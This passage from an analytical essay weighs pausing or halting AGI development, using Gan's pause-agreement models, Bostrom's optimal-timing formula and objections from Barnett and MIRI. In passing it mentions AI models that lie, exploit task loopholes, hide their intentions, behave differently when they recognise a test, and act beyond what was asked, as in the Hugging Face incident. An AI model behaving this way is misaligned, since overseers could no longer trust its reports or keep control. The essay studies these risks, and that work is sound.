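|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes, just |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The remaining delay shrinks only because compute grows. If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, and methods did not improve, the follower would still need 12 months whether the pause lasted two years or ten. Stopping chip production during a joint pause therefore preserves more of the delay after the pause ends, and it also helps the pause last as long as planned.

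The date, month 18.9, is much less reliable than the reasoning, because Gan chose the values and the cost of inspection as illustrations. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8 of a planned three-year pause, by which time a country that cheated could no longer catch up before everyone resumed. If inspection cost twice as much, neither country would sign. If a country needed two months to restart its own development, the agreement would hold only through month 10.9. If both countries promised to do the same safety research and inspectors checked it, the agreement would hold through month 25.5, because complying would be safer and so more valuable.

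A closer rival makes agreement harder. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, was still six months behind, and learned nothing from the leader's methods, it could catch up within 4.4 months of the first day of a pause, and at the assumed cost no agreement could start. American export controls might therefore make a pause with China easier to maintain, unless they also persuaded China to refuse one.

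The standard of deterrence is also low. Inspectors would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time, and the agreement works only because a country that weighs its average gain would decide not to try. Few governments would accept such odds on a matter of survival. Yet at the assumed cost, raising the chance of discovery even to 50 per cent would require a catch-up time of about 12.5 months, slightly more than the follower needs at the beginning.

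Greater fear of AI would not necessarily make the agreement stronger either. If governments accepted the 75 per cent risk of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's example, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat to race would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. Under that assumption, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

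Plan A relies on a five-year pause. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its creators think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. By Gan's figures, the pause would need either much cheaper inspection than his example assumes or a limit on compute, which Plan A lets both countries keep building.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

Negotiators could base the agreement on how much time it leaves to respond. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal limited its centrifuges and enriched uranium to keep it at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-equipped team would need to build a gravely dangerous system, starting with the models and chips that a pause permits. Governments would choose a minimum breakout time and set the limits to match, instead of freezing AI at whatever level it had reached.

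The resulting limit on capability may be far below the level that is dangerous. If each new model speeds up research on the next, getting from 80 per cent of a dangerous ability to 100 takes less time than getting from 60 to 80. A harmless model could therefore be too good a starting point for building a dangerous one. Governments could permit only weaker models, permit fewer chips, or do some of both. If they permitted stronger models, they would need a tighter limit on chips.

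The limits would also have to change during the pause. Suppose breakout time is three years at the start and a cheat's research capacity triples yearly along with everyone else's. By the same arithmetic as the catch-up formula, breakout time falls to about 25 months after one year and 15 months after two. To keep it at three years, governments would have to stop capacity from growing or keep tightening the limits. If somebody published a much better training method, governments might have to order companies to delete their strongest models. Deletion could not set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, and no government could be sure that its rival had deleted every copy.

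A cautious minimum for breakout time might be two to three years, which would leave governments about a year to act even if the true figure were less than half the estimate. But breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than it was for Iran. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium, and physicists know how much work each stage of enrichment takes. The equivalent figure for AI is a forecast of when dangerous AI would arrive, and forecasters already disagree about that. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the breakout time from today's frontier is already well under two years, and a pause would have to begin by withdrawing models that people now use. If Naam's doubts about the benchmarks are justified, governments could permit every existing model and still have years to respond.

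## What the time would be worth

If a halt delayed AGI by five years, after allowing for any catch-up once it ended, the surest gain would be five more years of life for everyone if AGI is going to kill us all, even if nobody learned anything in that time. Safety researchers could also use the years to make a catastrophe less likely, and governments could use them to set up the inspectors, laws and treaties they now lack. The public could have a say too. A company that builds a dangerous system risks the lives of billions of people, hardly any of whom have agreed to it.

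The clearest harm from a halt would be more deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and medicine developed by superintelligent AI might save many of them. A halt would also delay economic growth, and people would have to face pandemics, wars and the misuse of existing AI without help from better systems. The halt might never end, or the people who enforced it might keep their power afterwards.

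### A break-even rule

Delay is worth it when the reduction in risk, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the loss from the delay itself. The smallest reduction in risk that would justify the delay is therefore the loss from the delay divided by the loss from a catastrophe.

For example, assume that:

- 8 billion people are alive, with 40 years left on average if nobody builds AGI;
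- safe AGI would give each of them another 1,400 years, which is Bostrom's figure for people who always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old;
- AGI built now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone;
- a halt delays AGI by five years, during which 310 million people die of ordinary causes.

Counting only people now alive, the calculation has these steps:

1. The 310 million people miss 1,400 years each, or 434 billion years of life. They would have had those years only if AGI was safe, so the expected loss is 80 per cent of that, or 347 billion.
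2. Everybody gets up to five years of ordinary life before AGI, worth about 39 billion years in total. The net cost is therefore 308 billion years.
3. At the end of the halt, 7.69 billion people are still alive. A catastrophe would cost them about 10,770 billion years.
4. Dividing 308 by 10,770 gives 2.9 per cent. The delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from 20 per cent to about 17.

The case against delay depends on the 1,400-year figure. If AGI's medicine added only 20 years to each life, the delay would be worth it even if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. It would lose an expected 5 billion years of life through missed treatment but gain nearly 8 billion by postponing a possible catastrophe. Economic growth hardly changes the answer. If life after AGI were twice as good as well as longer, the loss from delay and the loss from a catastrophe would both roughly double, and the break-even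 reduction in risk would be 3.0 percentage points.

Other dangers matter somewhat more. If safe AGI would have prevented disasters that have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, the break-even reduction rises by 0.4 points. The chance that a halt never ends matters most. If that chance is 10 per cent, the break-even reduction rises from 2.9 points to about 11.8, because a permanent halt loses nearly all of the 1,400 years.

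The delay needs to remove much less risk to be worthwhile if future generations count. Suppose that, if humanity survives, a thousand people will eventually live for every person alive today, also for 1,400 years each. A catastrophe would then destroy about a thousand times as much life, while a five-year delay would lose no more than before, because it would only make the future lives start later. The delay is therefore worth it if it removes 0.003 percentage points of risk, or one chance in 35,000. If each future person is given a hundredth of the weight of a living one, the delay still needs to remove only about 0.26 points.

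Counting future generations doesn't make every halt worthwhile, though. If people without AGI would live 75 years instead of 1,400, a permanent halt would be nearly as bad for future generations as extinction. A 10 per cent chance that the halt becomes permanent would then raise the break-even reduction in risk to about 8 percentage points. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future should therefore worry very little about a five-year delay compared with the chance that it never ends.

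### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) applies this reasoning to an extreme case. Galaxies last for billions of years, so humanity could last that long if it settled them. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

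Matthew Barnett of Mechanize has objected that this depends on several doubtful assumptions, including that two settled galaxies are twice as good as one, that nothing is lost if everyone alive dies painlessly and other people take their place, and that future welfare counts almost as much as present welfare. A civilisation that waits a million years would also have to end up as good as one that doesn't, although people who think human values are fragile should expect them to change in that time. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also opposes using the essay to justify slowing AI. It describes the view it rejects as treating AI differently from housing, medicine and even war, because only AI is supposed to threaten humanity's existence.

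These objections are good ones against waiting millions of years but much weaker against waiting five years, because human values will not change much in that time and nobody discounts the near future heavily. A supporter of a short halt only needs to give future people some weight.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In 2026 Bostrom asked what timing would be best for people who already exist, leaving out future generations. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching it now and never launching it. If a person can expect to live another 1,400 years after a successful launch and 40 years without one, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them is below 97 per cent, since 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97. If success would give them only 60 years, the limit falls to 33 per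 cent.

A more realistic choice is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that a share *m*₀ of people, 1/40, die each year before superintelligence, and a share *m*₁, 1/1,400, each year after a safe launch. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year as safety research advances. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the wait that gives people the most years of life on average is

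*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if that is negative. At the best moment, another month of research would save exactly as many expected years of life as another month of ordinary deaths would cost. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
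| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 21.3 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Waits are short when safety research is fast, because the work is soon done. At most levels of risk, they are also short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Waits are long only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

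Bostrom then adds complications, most of which change the waits moderately. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people also value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the centuries after a safe launch count for less, and the best wait rises to 11.3 years. If, in addition, life after the launch is twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

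The assumption about ordinary deaths has a much larger effect. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent, by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. People have about 40 years left on average, but most will die decades from now, so the formula overstates how many would die in the first years of waiting. For a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, a death rate of 0.8 per cent raises the best wait from eight months to nearly 11 years. The short waits in the table are therefore weaker evidence against a halt than they appear.

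### When a pause would help most

Like supporters of a surgical pause, Bostrom thinks a late pause would do the most good. He would start it once somebody has built AGI, so that researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with safety research. He expects a burst of progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

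This plan requires that developers can control such a system while they study it and that they still have time to pause. If rivals are only months behind, the leader may not have the year or more in which Bostrom expects the most useful research. He accepts that competition would limit a pause by one company, but still finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends on its own when a rival catches up. He thinks a worldwide prohibition is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent.

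### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom is trying to serve.

Another reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the chance of extinction could also stand for the share of people who die. Under that reading, a launch could be certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the other 3 per cent another 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years each, slightly better than 40, so the launch would be the better choice in the simplest model. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. In a later model, Bostrom counts each extra year as worth less than the last, but with his middle value for this effect, the limit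 in the simple comparison falls only from 97 to about 93 per cent. The objection is a good reason not to decide by average years of life alone, but it has less force against a launch in which everyone faces the same small risk.

The surgery comparison has a similar weakness, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that endangered everyone. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually shorten the best delay. That is a fair point against healthy people who want to wait, but it doesn't show that the old and the sick would agree to the risk, since many care about their grandchildren, as he acknowledges.

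In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that its conclusion presents results as general, though they depend on counting only existing people. The reply was that this restriction is in the subtitle, and that governments usually decide on an even narrower basis. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he wrote that readers should not fixate on the numbers and that he might never complete his planned analysis for future generations. The paper and *Astronomical Waste* answer different questions, so the newer work doesn't withdraw the older one, and someone who cares about both present and future people needs both answers.

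### What a pause does if nobody learns anything

In the break-even example, AGI was dangerous only at the moment of launch. Gan separates two kinds of danger. The first comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and it adds up for as long as the model is there. The second comes from each step to a stronger model. Slowing down adds to the first and leaves the second unchanged unless people learn something.

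In Gan's 18-month scenario, a laboratory that develops AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of losing control is 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

Suppose the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing. If its compute doesn't grow, the pause only adds danger, because 12 months with the first model add 0.028 to *H*. If its compute doubles every six months, the laboratory also moves faster after the pause through the later stages, when its models are most dangerous. That lowers *H* by 0.201, for a net fall of 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The pause helps here only because of the stock of unused chips, which is usually an argument against pausing.

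The same pause is harmful if it comes late, because the laboratory's model is more dangerous by then. After month 12.8, the risk of holding that model during the pause exceeds the risk that the pause later prevents. A long slowdown can also do harm. If a limit on research stretches the 18 months to 30 and safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of ability.

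These results assume that each step is equally dangerous however quickly the laboratory takes it. If haste makes people careless, faster progress after a pause could cancel the 4.7 points. Learning makes a far bigger difference. If the laboratory spends the 12 months at the start on safety research and then resumes at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent.

Gan worked out how productive safety research is from the AI Futures Project's illustrative risk figures, and nobody has measured that productivity, so the 15 per cent is not a forecast. He usually finds an early pause best, whereas Bostrom prefers a late one. But if stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early became useless later, the best time to pause would be after about nine months. Even then, pausing at the start would leave a risk of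 30 per cent instead of 27, so the date matters much less than what researchers do with the time.

### The case against an indefinite halt

Barnett argued against an indefinite halt in 2023, starting from the worry that a pause may outlast its planned end. Germany's 2011 suspension of part of its nuclear industry, for example, was meant to last three months but became part of the complete phase-out. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10 to 50 per cent. He thought a pause that lasts until companies prove their systems safe could go on for decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely.

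Barnett expected the benefits of extra time to shrink and the downsides to grow as a halt went on. Any country that left the agreement could become enormously rich, which is a stronger temptation than the one that leads countries to become tax havens. Because chips and methods would keep improving, he concluded that a halt of more than a few decades would probably need a world government with the surveillance powers of a police state. That government's habits might outlast the halt, as political differences between eastern and western Germany have outlasted communism.

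One reader replied that governments would sooner abandon a halt than accept a police state. That seems right for most democracies, so a halt there is more likely to end too early than to end in tyranny. The reply is less reassuring about governments that already watch their citizens closely and would welcome another reason to do so.

Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe was clearly coming, but he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract to justify a police state. He pointed out that GPT-4 already understood most of the nuances of human morality. This was reasonable evidence that AI can learn what people want, but weaker evidence that more capable systems will act on it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked for, though it was far from a takeover. Barnett preferred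 licences for powerful systems and compulsory insurance for AI companies, and he was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad.

### The case for decades

The MIRI researchers give their reasons for a halt of decades in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody can read from a model's weights why it made a choice, or change them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users, finding loopholes in their tasks and producing forbidden answers when people phrase a request cleverly. The researchers expect harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

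If they are right about that, trial and error cannot make superintelligence safe, because there would be no chance to try again after the first serious error. That would also rule out Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and study it at that stage. The MIRI researchers want the halt to begin before any system can automate AI research, since such a system could produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

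They also call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. In one of the surveys behind that figure, from 2023, 38 per cent of AI researchers said that if AI came to outperform humans at every task, there would be at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Such surveys show that the worry is common among people who know the field, but they are poor evidence about the size of the risk, since nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

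### Differences of fact and differences of value

Much of this dispute is about facts. By Bostrom's formula, the best wait is 21 years if superintelligence is 95 per cent likely to kill everyone and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, or 31 years if the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year. Someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore support a halt lasting decades if the MIRI researchers are right about how hard alignment is.

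An online exchange shows the same thing. An opponent of pausing AI wrote that a 0.001 percentage point reduction in risk would not justify a five-year delay, but that a 10-point reduction would make the case much stronger. Two supporters replied that they expected a reduction of about 10 points or more. Even if all three agreed on how much risk reduction would justify the delay, they could still disagree about how much a pause would reduce risk, and therefore about whether to pause.

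At lower levels of risk, values matter more. If the risk is 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is zero, while the MIRI researchers call the same risk intolerable. Part of this disagreement comes from the formula's exaggerated death rate. Most of the rest is about whether future generations count and whether it is acceptable to gamble everyone's lives for a chance at much longer ones.

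It matters who decides when to launch AGI. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks, presumably because they give no weight to future generations. An ageing executive or head of state might launch a system years before most voters would want it, without being wrong about the facts.

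People also disagree about whether governments can end a halt once it has begun. Barnett thinks a long halt would tend to keep being extended, and Bostrom describes how this could happen without anybody intending it. When the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so officials postpone the launch. The officials who face the next date are also mostly healthy and not very old, and they do the same. By the arithmetic of the break-even example, a 10 per cent chance of such repeated postponement matters more than the deaths during a five-year delay.

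### What has to happen during a halt

A halt only postpones the danger unless the risk is lower when it ends. A laboratory could cover its costs during a pause by selling more of today's products, but in Gan's scenario, using all compute to serve customers produces safety knowledge at half the usual rate. Moving the research compute to safety instead produces it at about twice the usual rate.

People may need to learn a lot. Researchers have to halve the danger from the scenario's strongest model nearly six times to bring it below about 5 per cent a month. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory spends all its compute on safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes nearly three years. In a pause of a few weeks, like those of 2026, researchers could fix security flaws but could not do much of this work.

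Someone also has to be able to tell whether the risk has fallen. Bostrom models tests that a system fails more often the more dangerous it is. In his model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date. The tests can identify a terrible system but can rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and real models that recognise a test could make the results even less informative. Better tests would therefore be one of the most valuable products of a halt, but they would help only if the people in charge were willing to stop a launch after a failed test and allow one after a series of passes.

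Governments could make that more likely by deciding before the halt begins who will judge the results and what would count as good enough. If they waited until the end, supporters and opponents of restarting could each choose the standard that suited them. An agreed test would also give voters a definite standard to accept or reject, which is closer to consent than an opinion poll about superintelligence.

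Medical research could reduce the number of people who die while waiting for AGI. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that new treatments will cut deaths from ageing by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. Such treatments might come from ordinary research or from specialised AI that most plans for a halt would leave legal. Spending money on them during a halt would save lives at once and weaken the best argument for ending the halt too soon.
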